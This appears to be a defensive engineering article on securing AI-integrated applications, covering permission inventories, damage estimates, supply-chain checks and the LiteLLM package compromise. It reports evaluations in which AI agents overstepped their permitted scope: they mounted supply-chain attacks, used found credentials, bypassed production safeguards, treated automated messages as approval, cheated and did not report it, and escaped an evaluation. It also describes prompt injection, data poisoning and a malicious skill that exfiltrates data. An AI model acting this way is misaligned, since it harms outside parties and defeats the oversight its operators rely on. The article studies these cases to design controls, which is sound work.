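# Software-engineering controls for AI-integrated applications: secure pipelines, code control, separate environments and backups

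## AI components and the ways they are compromised

Software-engineering controls are the rules and mechanisms a software team uses to limit what can go wrong while it builds, changes and runs a program. The familiar ones are automatic security checks, rules on who may change the code, separation between the copy under development and the live system, and backups. Teams developed them over decades for programs that people wrote and operated. Many programs now include a language model, which generates text in response to the text it receives. Some let the model read company records, operate other software or edit code. Most of the old controls still apply, but several depend on assumptions about people and fixed programs that don't hold for a model.

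### The parts of an AI-integrated application

An AI-integrated application combines ordinary code, data and services with a model or agent that provides part of its functionality. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and sends back the result. This repeats until the output indicates that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit.

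When a customer asks an online shop's support assistant for a refund, for example, ordinary code checks the login and passes the message to the agent software. The agent software assembles a *prompt*, the whole text that the model will receive, from the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and retrieved data such as the returns policy and the order record. The model's output may contain a request in a fixed format, such as a call to the refund tool for a certain order and amount. A tool is a function that uses a credential, in this case a key to the payment service. The agent software reads the request and calls the function, which issues the refund.

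In this sequence, the model only outputs text, and ordinary code acts on that text by calling the payment service. Many of the most useful controls are applied at this step, because the code can refuse a request before making the call.

An *AI component* is any AI-specific part of an application: the model, its prompts and settings, the data it retrieves, the tools it may call, or the agent software that runs it. Each can change independently, and a two-word edit to a prompt can alter behaviour as much as rewriting a function. A component's *reach* is everything it could read, change or destroy with the credentials and network access available to it, which may be much more than its task requires.

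The support assistant is a model embedded in a product. A *coding agent*, by contrast, writes code and runs commands on a developer's machine or in the team's build system. The embedded model constantly reads text from strangers, but its developers chose a fixed set of tools for it in advance. A coding agent usually has a command line, so it can use whatever is installed on the machine, and it often works under the developer's own credentials. A flaw it writes into a program can also still leak data long after the agent has been switched off.

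### Three kinds of compromise

An AI component is compromised when it acts against its owner's interest. This can result from tampering or hostile input, but it can also happen without an attacker.

Tampering means that someone has altered a component, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, a tool or a stored prompt. Suppose an attacker plants documents in a free model's training data so that a certain rare phrase makes the model write insecure code. A team then downloads the model, and the team's tests pass because none of them contains the phrase. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this kind of attack, called data poisoning, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded in October 2025 that it may be easier than people had believed.

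Hostile input can compromise an application without changing any of the parts the team installed. The usual form is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in its input as an instruction although its owner did not intend it as one. A customer's email to the shop might include a line telling the assistant to refund the order twice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more serious case. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought that no attacker could exploit them. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers that the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had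 logged in. An injection can therefore make an ordinary software flaw exploitable when it otherwise would not be.

A model can also go beyond its task without being prompted to. A coding agent that lacks permission for a step may find a colleague's password in a file and use it. OpenAI simulated its internal coding work and flagged roughly similar cases by GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists some of these cases: the model extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and it changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard.

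AISI has measured this behaviour, starting with an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, then simulated the same kind of situation. The model under test received a hard security challenge with a stated set of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and everyone on it, so no real system could be harmed. The researchers generated 100 scenarios, ran each one five times, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers,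 the separate filters that normally block such activity. They counted how often the model attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning that it tried to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project to reach the target. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, tested on a smaller set of scenarios, made no such attempts. The count includes attempts that the simulated project maintainer rejected, although Help Net Security describes the attacks as completed.

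How far this applies to real work is uncertain. Souly and colleagues name *simulation awareness* as the main limitation: a model may act differently if it notices signs that it is in a simulation, and they believe this may have driven some of Astra's behaviour. However, the July incident happened on the live internet. So did a break-in that month at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Help Net Security also recounts, by agents that had escaped an OpenAI evaluation. The problem also extends beyond one developer. In the simulations of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models took unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 most often.

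OpenAI's own figures seem to show the opposite, but they are compatible with AISI's result. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across the simulated coding tasks (34 against 73 in 54,218 tasks, according to Socket). Everyday coding tasks presumably seldom block the agent's authorised route while leaving an unauthorised one open, as AISI designed its scenarios to do. For a team that runs coding agents, OpenAI's rate for Astra of about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use. At that rate, an organisation that runs 5,000 tasks a day would still see about three flags a day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's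 alignment evaluations, but showed more signs of recognising them as evaluations.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest response to these problems is to write a rule into the prompt, such as "never refund more than £50" or "never touch the production database". This helps, but it doesn't enforce a limit the way a file permission does. The model receives the rule, the customer's message and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and computes its output from all of it. Training has made the model more likely to follow the owner's rule, but nothing in that computation checks the finished output against the rule and blocks violations. With a file permission, the program has to open the file through the operating system, which checks the permission and denies access if it isn't allowed, whatever the program computed beforehand.

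Souly and colleagues measured how much a rule reduces violations. They took the ten scenarios that had most often brought out the behaviour in early tests, where Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs, and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The count fell to 4 of 49, or about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could lie anywhere from roughly 2% to 20%. At 8%, and if runs were independent, twenty runs would produce at least one violation with probability 1 − (45/49)^20, or about 82%. These were the worst ten scenarios with the filters off, so the figure is not a forecast for a support assistant, but even at a lower rate, a violation becomes likely over enough runs.

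Approval given as text has the same weakness. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, and the software sent back a stock message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated that message as permission, sometimes even after stating that it was probably automated. A reliable approval has to be something the component can neither produce nor reinterpret, such as a signature from a key it doesn't hold.

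Controls outside the model depend only on the request, not on what led to it, so a team doesn't have to predict which kind of compromise is most likely or correctly diagnose one while it is happening. If the payment service caps the payment key held by the shop's assistant at £50, a £5,000 refund fails whether an attacker poisoned the model, an email steered it, or the model attempted the refund without outside influence. Diagnosis is hard. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

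This approach has gaps. The capped key would not stop a hundred wrongful refunds of £49, because each is within the permitted amount. Some measures do depend on the cause. Checking the signature on a model file catches only tampering, and a filter for suspicious text helps only against hostile input. The outside control is also software, and a capable agent can attack it. According to Help Net Security, AISI cautions that sandboxing (running code in isolation with limits on files, network and credentials) could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

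### What the older controls took for granted

The controls that can do this job predate language models, and their designers had particular people and programs in mind.

*DevSecOps* is the practice of running security checks automatically at every stage of building, releasing and operating software, instead of once before release. Tools scan new code for known kinds of flaws, look up outside packages in lists of vulnerabilities, and run tests on every change. Relying on these checks means assuming that a program that passes its tests today will behave the same way tomorrow, and that the code is what needs inspecting. An AI model can break both assumptions, because it can answer the same question differently on two occasions and a document in plain English can redirect it.

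The checks run in a *pipeline*, the automated steps that build, test and deploy each change. Pipelines often hold powerful credentials because they install software on live servers. This was tolerable when pipelines only ran written scripts, which someone could read beforehand. An AI agent in a pipeline chooses its commands during the run, so no one can read them beforehand.

A *code control policy* is an enforced rule on who may propose, approve, merge and release a change. These policies commonly require a second person to approve each change. That requirement assumes that two accounts belong to two people, that the author can answer for the work, and that authors don't write much faster than their colleagues can read. A coding agent working under a developer's account undermines all three assumptions.

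An *environment* is a separate set of servers, data and credentials: development for trying things out, staging for rehearsal, and production for the live service. Teams could once be less strict about keeping environments separate, because a production password in a development folder often did no harm if the only people who found it knew not to use it. But a coding agent searches folders quickly and may try what it finds. One such agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS.

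Backups are copies from which a team can restore lost data. The designers of older backup schemes planned for disk failures and human error, but they trusted administrators, who could delete the copies as easily as make them. Ransomware gangs exploited that trust before AI agents existed, by destroying the backups before encrypting the live data. The defence against them, which also applies unchanged to agents, is the *immutable backup*, a copy that no one, including an administrator of the live system, can alter or delete before a set date.

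### Four principles from 1975

Existing theory covers all of this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information stored in computers with many users. Four of them matter most here.

*Least privilege* is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors. That reasoning suits AI components, which can fail without an attacker.

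*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If the designer forgets a rule, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets the access through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The line that Souly and colleagues added to their instructions is in effect a fail-safe default, but no mechanism enforced it, and it was not followed in four of 49 runs.

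*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A coding agent's "always allow" button does this. The developer approves a command once, and the approval still applies when the agent later runs the same command in quite different circumstances.

*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys held by separate parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. The parties have to be independent of each other. Two agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned document are closer to one party than two, because whatever steers the first may well steer the second.

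### How official guidance treats the transfer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats AI as an addition to ordinary secure development. Its *Secure Software Development Framework* is a core set of practices that a team can add to its existing development process. Version 1.1, published in February 2022, was still the latest final version in May 2026. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft successor, and the comment period for it closed in January 2026. NIST published a separate profile for generative AI in July 2024, which keeps the base framework and adds practices specific to developing AI models. A team needs other guidance for how an agent behaves after release.

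The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose ranked lists of risks are standard reading for developers. It published its third list for language-model applications in August 2026. The list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, which ranked sixth in the 2025 list, is a newer name for a breach of least privilege. It means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

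The ranking deserves some caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the top entry, prompt injection, has relatively few recorded cases. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* takes to mean that existing defences keep the count down. That may be right, but the count could also be low because victims fail to recognise the attack or because it is rarer than practitioners fear. According to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed, about three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incident data, so first place reflects informed opinion more than measured frequency. TechFeed also reports the design rule of the project's leads, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, which is to strengthen what surrounds the model to contain the damage when someone fools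 it, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025. felipepenha's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic* summarises its tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", as covering agents that act outside their guardrails or design through loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour. This resembles the unprompted departures that AISI recorded. OWASP (2026) has mapped its language-model list to both this agentic list and NIST's guidance, so a team that already follows NIST can trace a new risk back to practices it knows.

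## Estimating the damage each AI component could do

To judge whether a component has too many permissions, a team needs to know what the component could do with them and roughly how much that would cost. The team can work this out with an inventory and a short calculation.

The online shop and its support assistant are invented examples, with amounts now in US dollars. The assistant reads customer messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop's developers use a coding agent on their own laptops to write and test its software.

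### Making the inventory

The team first lists every AI component and the credentials, files and network routes available to each one. It then identifies the data and actions that each of these gives access to, and marks the actions that nobody can undo.

The list of components should cover prompts, tools and data sources as well as models. RAND, a US research institute, recommends a central inventory of the models in production and a separate access token with minimum privileges for each application. The rest of the inventory also depends on separate tokens. If the shop's assistant shared a payment key with the checkout page, the payment logs wouldn't show which had issued a refund, and the shop couldn't cancel the assistant's access without closing the checkout.

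An estimate can easily miss things that a component can reach but that the team never deliberately gave it, such as a password in a forgotten settings file when a coding agent runs under a developer's account. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports finding text resembling credentials in about 1 in 31 of the public code repositories searched. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any limit on permissions, compared with 33% of the workflow files that automate builds. The software that looked for these declarations was fragile, and a team may set its limits somewhere else, but in most cases nobody could learn the agent's limits by reading its configuration.

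The list also includes outside tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and functions that use system resources in 1,237. Many of those applications presumably need these functions, but a plugin can inherit broad privileges from the machine it runs on, regardless of what its own job requires. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers that anyone on the internet can contact and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method for controlling who may connect. Many such servers disappeared or changed within days, which suggests they were more likely experiments than commercial services, so the figure probably overstates the problem for established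 products.

Part of the shop's inventory might look like this:

| Component | Available to it | What that opens | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Payment key | Refunds on any past order | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Support assistant | Order database login | Every customer's name, address and orders | Not once someone has copied them |
| Coding agent | Developer's repository token | Changes to all the shop's code | Usually, from the version history |
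| Coding agent | Production database password in an old settings file | Reading, altering or deleting every order | Only back to the last backup |
| Coding agent | Unrestricted internet access | Sending any readable file anywhere | No |

No task requires the production password, and the developers may have forgotten it, but it represents the worst damage in the table.

Reading the table row by row understates the danger because permissions combine. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. The shop's coding agent could use the password to read the customer records and the internet connection to send them out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the point to permissions spread across several agents and proposes looking for dangerous combinations during design.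 If the shop's assistant files customer complaints as bug reports and the coding agent reads them, a stranger's text can reach a component with far more power than the assistant. The inventory therefore needs an entry wherever one component's output becomes another's input.

A simple yes or no is often enough to mark actions that nobody can undo. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale based on whether an action is reversible and how far its effects reach. A reversible read or draft within the user's own data has weight 1, a reversible action that touches a third party has 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user has 9, and an irreversible action that touches a third party or money has 27. A refund belongs in the top tier. The scale has no obvious place for a bulk read of other people's data, which the shop should treat as irreversible.

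An inventory also goes out of date, because new features request more access and teams may never withdraw a retired feature's access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, grades organisations by what they could answer during an incident. Organisations with no inventory can answer nothing, while those with only a list of credentials know which ones exist but not what those credentials give access to. An organisation can work out what an intruder could have touched only if the list links each credential to an owner, a purpose and its actual permissions.

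### Whether agents use permissions they don't need

An unneeded permission adds risk because an agent may use it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more power than the task required. For instance, a model could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database, which bypassed the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the models each used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks, or just under 10%. It did this 5 times before any ordinary tool had failed, 13 times after one had failed and 35 times after two had.

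Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reused the tasks with eight models. When every tool worked at the first attempt, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. With the temporary errors, the same two models turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. A team that tests an agent only while everything works may therefore overestimate how well it will behave during an outage.

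The main experiment added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The largest improvement was on Qwen3.5-397B, where premature use of a powerful tool fell from 38.4% to 19.1% of tasks. Much of this was only delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The model still used one in 39.3% of tasks, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforcement, not instead of it.

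Models can choose overly broad tools even when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models which tools they would use for 1,543 requests about email, online retail and files. The models received a written description of the permitted scope, but no explicit instruction to use the least privilege. They picked tools outside the minimum set for between 44% and 61% of the requests. This measure is strict because it counts even harmless extra tools, and the models only named tools without running them. Tool design also seems to matter. The broad tools typically needed fewer details, such as an item or account number, and the rate of picking tools outside the minimum set reached 92% where a broader option looked quicker or simpler. Developers can at least make the narrow tool easier to use than the broad one.

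All three experiments used artificial sets of interchangeable tools, so their percentages don't predict how often an agent will overreach in real use. Real permissions are also harder to rank. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that reviewers for the 544 tasks discarded any case where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, took actions that the user's request didn't authorise or need. One skill for charting working hours also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the machine's command history. When estimating damage, it is therefore safer to assume that a compromised component will use everything the inventory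 lists for it, not just what it normally uses.

### The damage formula

For harm that accumulates action by action, a rough estimate of the loss is:

L = r × v × (d + s)

Here r is the number of harmful actions per hour, v is the loss per action, d is the number of hours until someone detects the problem, and s is the number of hours needed to stop it. Both r and v should be the highest the controls allow, because an attacker has no reason to keep to normal volumes.

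Suppose the payment service limits the assistant's key to 60 refunds an hour and $50 per refund. Staff take three hours to notice a wave of false refunds and another hour to cancel the key. The loss is 60 × $50 × 4, or $12,000. Without the limits, the assistant might issue one refund a second, or 3,600 an hour, at up to $500 each, for a loss of up to $7.2 million over the same four hours. A small shop would run out of money or refundable orders first, so $7.2 million is a ceiling, which the limits reduce by a factor of 600.

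Faster detection can't make up for missing caps here. If staff detected and stopped the uncapped assistant within one hour instead of four, the shop could still lose $1.8 million. With both caps in place, an extra hour of delay costs $3,000.

A limit on total refunds caps the loss even if nobody notices the problem. The shop could allow the assistant $6,000 of refunds a day, which would halve the $12,000 loss. But if the allowance resets at midnight, an incident that runs from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. can use two days' allowances and still cost $12,000. A limit over any 24-hour period avoids this.

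The formula works well for refunds but poorly for other kinds of harm. A single query might copy every customer's address, and stopping the assistant afterwards would not undo that. One command can also destroy the order database, and even with a good backup, the shop loses the orders placed since the last copy. Lost trust may cost more than the refunds, and nobody can reliably estimate that cost in advance. For these cases, it is more useful to estimate how many records one action can expose or destroy, and the best protection is to prevent the first action.

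### Why layers must be independent

No single control is certain to work, so teams layer several. The shop might combine a spending cap, a person's approval for large refunds and an alert that blocks the key when totals look unusual. If each layer fails against 5% of attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail against 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of attacks, or one in 8,000.

Suppose that one administrator's credential can change the cap, approve the refunds and switch off the alert. If that credential leaks in 1% of cases, all three layers fail together in at least 1% of cases, which is 80 times the 0.0125% rate for fully independent layers. If the layers are otherwise independent, the rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.012%. Adding a fourth layer that also fails 5% of the time, and that the same credential can disable, would only reduce this to about 1.001%, so splitting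 the credential would help far more.

The inventory helps identify where a failure in one component could affect another that seems unrelated. For example, if the administrator's credential is on a laptop where the coding agent works, a failure of the coding agent can disable the limits on the support assistant.

Layers can share a weakness even when they don't share a credential. Sharma and colleagues tested five systems that decide whether an agent's tool call may run, and all five relied on a language model, either to judge each call or to write the rules. Two such systems running on the same model would therefore be only partly independent. Attackers also search for inputs that get through, so when layers work alike, multiplying their average failure rates tends to underestimate the chance that they all fail.

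### Choosing what to do with each permission

For every entry in the inventory, the team can remove the permission, cap how fast or how far the component may use it, require a person's approval, or accept the risk.

The shop should remove any permission that a task clearly doesn't need. It should delete the production password from the developers' laptops and give the coding agent credentials that work only in the development environment. When the need is less clear, the shop should test it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the permissions that a coding agent's instruction files request, removes one at a time, and runs the task again. If the result still passes its functional tests, the task didn't need that permission. A shop could do the same by hand, replaying a week of customer conversations with one permission missing. The method depends on the quality of the tests,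 and a permission that the shop needs only once a quarter would look unnecessary.

Removing tools can make an agent less useful. In one small experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 40% of runs. Restricting them to a list of permitted tools reduced this to zero observed cases, but task success fell by 10%. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents, also found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made the product an agent. A team can measure the effect of restrictions before adopting them. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a framework that runs a coding benchmark under operating-system limits on network, files and privileges, then compares the agent's success and expense with those of an unrestricted run.

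Permissions that remain may still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a team can restrict access, including the arguments of a call (such as the recipient or amount) and the quantity of data it returns. Sharma and colleagues measured how much the arguments matter. For each of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, an existing security benchmark, they generated calls that the task didn't need. One task was to update a rent payment, and an attacker's instruction used the same tool to redirect a different payment. Permitting only the necessary tools by name left open 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm. Restricting the arguments as well left 0.2%, although the researchers wrote those restrictions from the benchmark's own solutions, which no real team has.

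Four of the five systems they tested left between 8% and 13% open. Claude Code's Auto mode, which approves or blocks calls without asking the user, left about 30% open, though that figure comes from a smaller set of calls. How much a system left open didn't predict how much it reduced task completion. With the same model making the decisions, Progent and AC4A left similar amounts open, but Progent didn't lower the overall task completion rate, while AC4A lowered it by 35 percentage points.

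The shop's refund tool is simpler than most of these tasks, and ordinary code can check its arguments. The order must belong to the logged-in customer, the amount can't exceed what they paid, and the money can only go back to the original card. These checks have to run on every call. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise each use. The caps belong in the payment service, where the assistant can't change them.

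RAND recommends limiting the number of requests from each source in a given period. The shop should count refunds across the whole payment key, since an attacker with a hundred customer accounts would otherwise get a hundred allowances. It can calculate the cap from the loss it could absorb. If that loss is $3,000, each refund can reach $50, and a problem takes four hours to detect and stop, the cap must be $3,000 ÷ ($50 × 4), or 15 refunds an hour. If the shop's busiest hour has 25 genuine refunds, it could raise the cap to 25 and either cut the time to detect and stop a problem to 2.4 hours, or keep the four hours and lower the automatic limit to $30 per refund.

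With the $30 limit, a person must approve larger refunds. If there are 40 of them a day and each takes two minutes, approval takes 80 minutes of staff time a day. That seems worthwhile, since at 25 refunds an hour the lower limit cuts the possible loss over four hours from $5,000 to $3,000. Sending all refunds to a person would defeat the purpose of the assistant, and someone who approves hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. Human approval suits actions that are rare and either expensive or irreversible. The approver should see the original order and payment records, because a compromised assistant could write a misleading summary.

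Limits on an AI component still leave room for some harm. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested attacks on a medical workflow that interprets X-rays. Added safeguards reduced the share of attacks that triggered unintended tools from 28% to zero in 25 trials. But attackers who placed false information in the clinical data fields still changed the diagnosis in 73.3% of 30 trials, compared with 76.7% before the safeguards, probably because the system was supposed to use those fields. A shop's assistant faces the same problem when a customer falsely claims that a $20 parcel arrived empty, as human staff did before it. The shop can reasonably accept that risk if someone records the estimate, takes responsibility for it, and recalculates it whenever the assistant gets a new tool or a higher limit.

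## Checking models, packages and tools before they enter the build

Limits on a component's permissions take effect once it is running. A malicious package can do harm before then, because it may run its code as soon as a developer installs it, with access to any credentials on the machine. Teams therefore check outside components before adding them to the *build*, the process that assembles an application from its source code and dependencies.

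Suppose the online shop wants to add a software package that connects its code to several model suppliers, a free model that sorts customer emails and runs on the shop's own server, and a parcel-tracking tool that a courier company operates. The same steps apply to all three, but they work much better on the package than on the model or the tool.

### The admission steps

The development team first records each outside model, package or tool in a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of every outside component in an application, with its version, its supplier and the other components it depends on. A model's entry should also give the file format, the base model if it was fine-tuned from one, and whatever the publisher discloses about the training data. If a component later turns out to be unsafe, the team can find out whether the application uses it by checking the list rather than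 searching every machine. The list doesn't itself show that any component is safe.

Next, the team fixes the exact version by its *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a hash from SHA-256, the usual method. The team keeps the hashes in a *lock file*, and the installer refuses any download that doesn't match. Most Python programmers download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that listing names and version numbers isn't enough, because without hashes the contents behind a version number could change. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the team approved, and that file could still be malicious.

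The shop then verifies the publisher's *signature*, which the publisher creates with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. *Build provenance* is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the file, and it can expose a file that someone uploaded by hand instead of through the project's normal process. Provenance is weaker evidence for a model, because training is expensive and seldom exactly repeatable, so outsiders can't rebuild the weights to check the statement.

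A scan checks a model, package or tool for known malware and vulnerabilities, and for suspicious features such as an installation script that reads passwords. A clean result means only that the scan found none of these.

The shop also refuses any release younger than a set age, so others have time to discover problems. PyPI calls this a "dependency cooldown" and uses three days as its example. A second scan at the end of the cooldown is worthwhile, since scanners may by then detect malware they missed on the first day.

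Finally, the shop copies the approved part to an *internal mirror*, its own store of outside parts, and sets developers' machines and the pipeline to download only from there. This makes the earlier steps hard to skip, although a mirror that fetches files from the internet on request can also give a confined agent a way to reach the internet.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, the kind of package the shop wants, lets an application use many model suppliers through one interface, so a machine that runs it often holds the keys to all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads. The second version, 1.82.8,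 also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts. The security company Corgea (2026) explains that this version could therefore steal credentials even on machines where no program used LiteLLM.

The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded without fixing its version (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and it ran in the same environment as the rest of the pipeline, where LiteLLM kept long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers took the credentials and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, as Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes, so reviewing only the source code would not have revealed the attack.

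| Step | Would it have stopped the bad release? |
|---|---|
| Bill of materials | No, but it would have shown a team quickly whether it was affected |
| Hash in a lock file | Yes, unless the team updated its lock file while the bad release was up |
| Signature and provenance | Only if LiteLLM's releases normally carried them and the installer refused one without |
| Scan | Probably not in the first hours |
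| Three-day wait | Yes |
| Internal mirror | Only if new releases needed approval or had to wait |

The LiteLLM attack is direct evidence for the value of fixed versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and its dependencies, used fixed versions and was not affected. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version.

A check on the publisher's account would have passed, since the attackers had valid credentials. A provenance check would have been more useful, because a release uploaded by hand would have lacked the usual statement from the build system. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace long-lived keys with short-lived ones and support such statements, and it now signs its Docker images. But the compromised scanner ran inside the pipeline, so the attackers might instead have altered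 the build and obtained a valid provenance statement for malicious code.

An internal mirror that copies new releases automatically can prolong an attack, because it may keep serving a malicious release after the public registry has removed it.

The same admission steps should therefore cover the tools that build and scan the application. The scanner also shouldn't run where it can read publishing credentials. PyPI advises pinning pipeline tools to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the source code, rather than a tag such as "v2", which someone can move to different code.

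Removing the package doesn't recover stolen credentials, so affected teams had to replace every secret on the machine. The number of victims remains unclear. Reports in August 2026 cited 434,000 pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations, but Corgea cautions that these figures are a reconstruction of possible exposure across a wider campaign that included Trivy, not a count of confirmed LiteLLM installations.

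### How long to wait

The two accounts of the incident differ on how long the bad release was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the count of 119,000 downloads better. At PyPI's estimated average of 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, across all versions. The bad release of Telnyx, another package the attackers hijacked, was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

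A three-day wait is 28 times as long as PyPI's figure for LiteLLM and 19 times as long as its figure for Telnyx. A one-day wait would have been enough for both. Without a wait, the risk depends on how often a team downloads new versions. If the shop's pipeline had fetched the latest LiteLLM once a day at a random time, it would have had about a 10.6% chance of hitting the 2.5-hour window. A pipeline that fetched it every hour would certainly have hit the window.

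The same wait also delays repairs. A rough estimate of the yearly cost is:

C = n × w × p × L

Here n is the number of security fixes a year that matter to the team, w is the wait in days, p is the chance per day that someone exploits an unfixed flaw, and L is the loss from a break-in. Suppose the team needs 20 such fixes a year, the daily chance is 0.1%, and a break-in costs $100,000. A three-day wait costs 20 × 3 × 0.001 × $100,000, or $6,000 a year.

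If attackers hijack one of the shop's packages once a year and hold it for as long as they held LiteLLM, the wait saves an average of $10,600 a year with daily downloads and $100,000 with hourly ones. At one hijacking every ten years, the savings fall to $1,060 and $10,000, so only the shop with hourly downloads still gains from waiting. Extending the wait to two weeks would raise its cost to $28,000 without adding any protection against releases that the registry removes within hours. These inputs are invented, and real flaws don't carry a constant daily risk. Attackers exploit some flaws within hours of publication, and the shop should install the fixes for those without waiting.

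Exempting security fixes from the wait removes most of its drawbacks. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, do this by default. The exemption should require a notice from someone other than the package's publisher and apply only to the version named in that notice. Otherwise, anyone with stolen publishing credentials could avoid the wait by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

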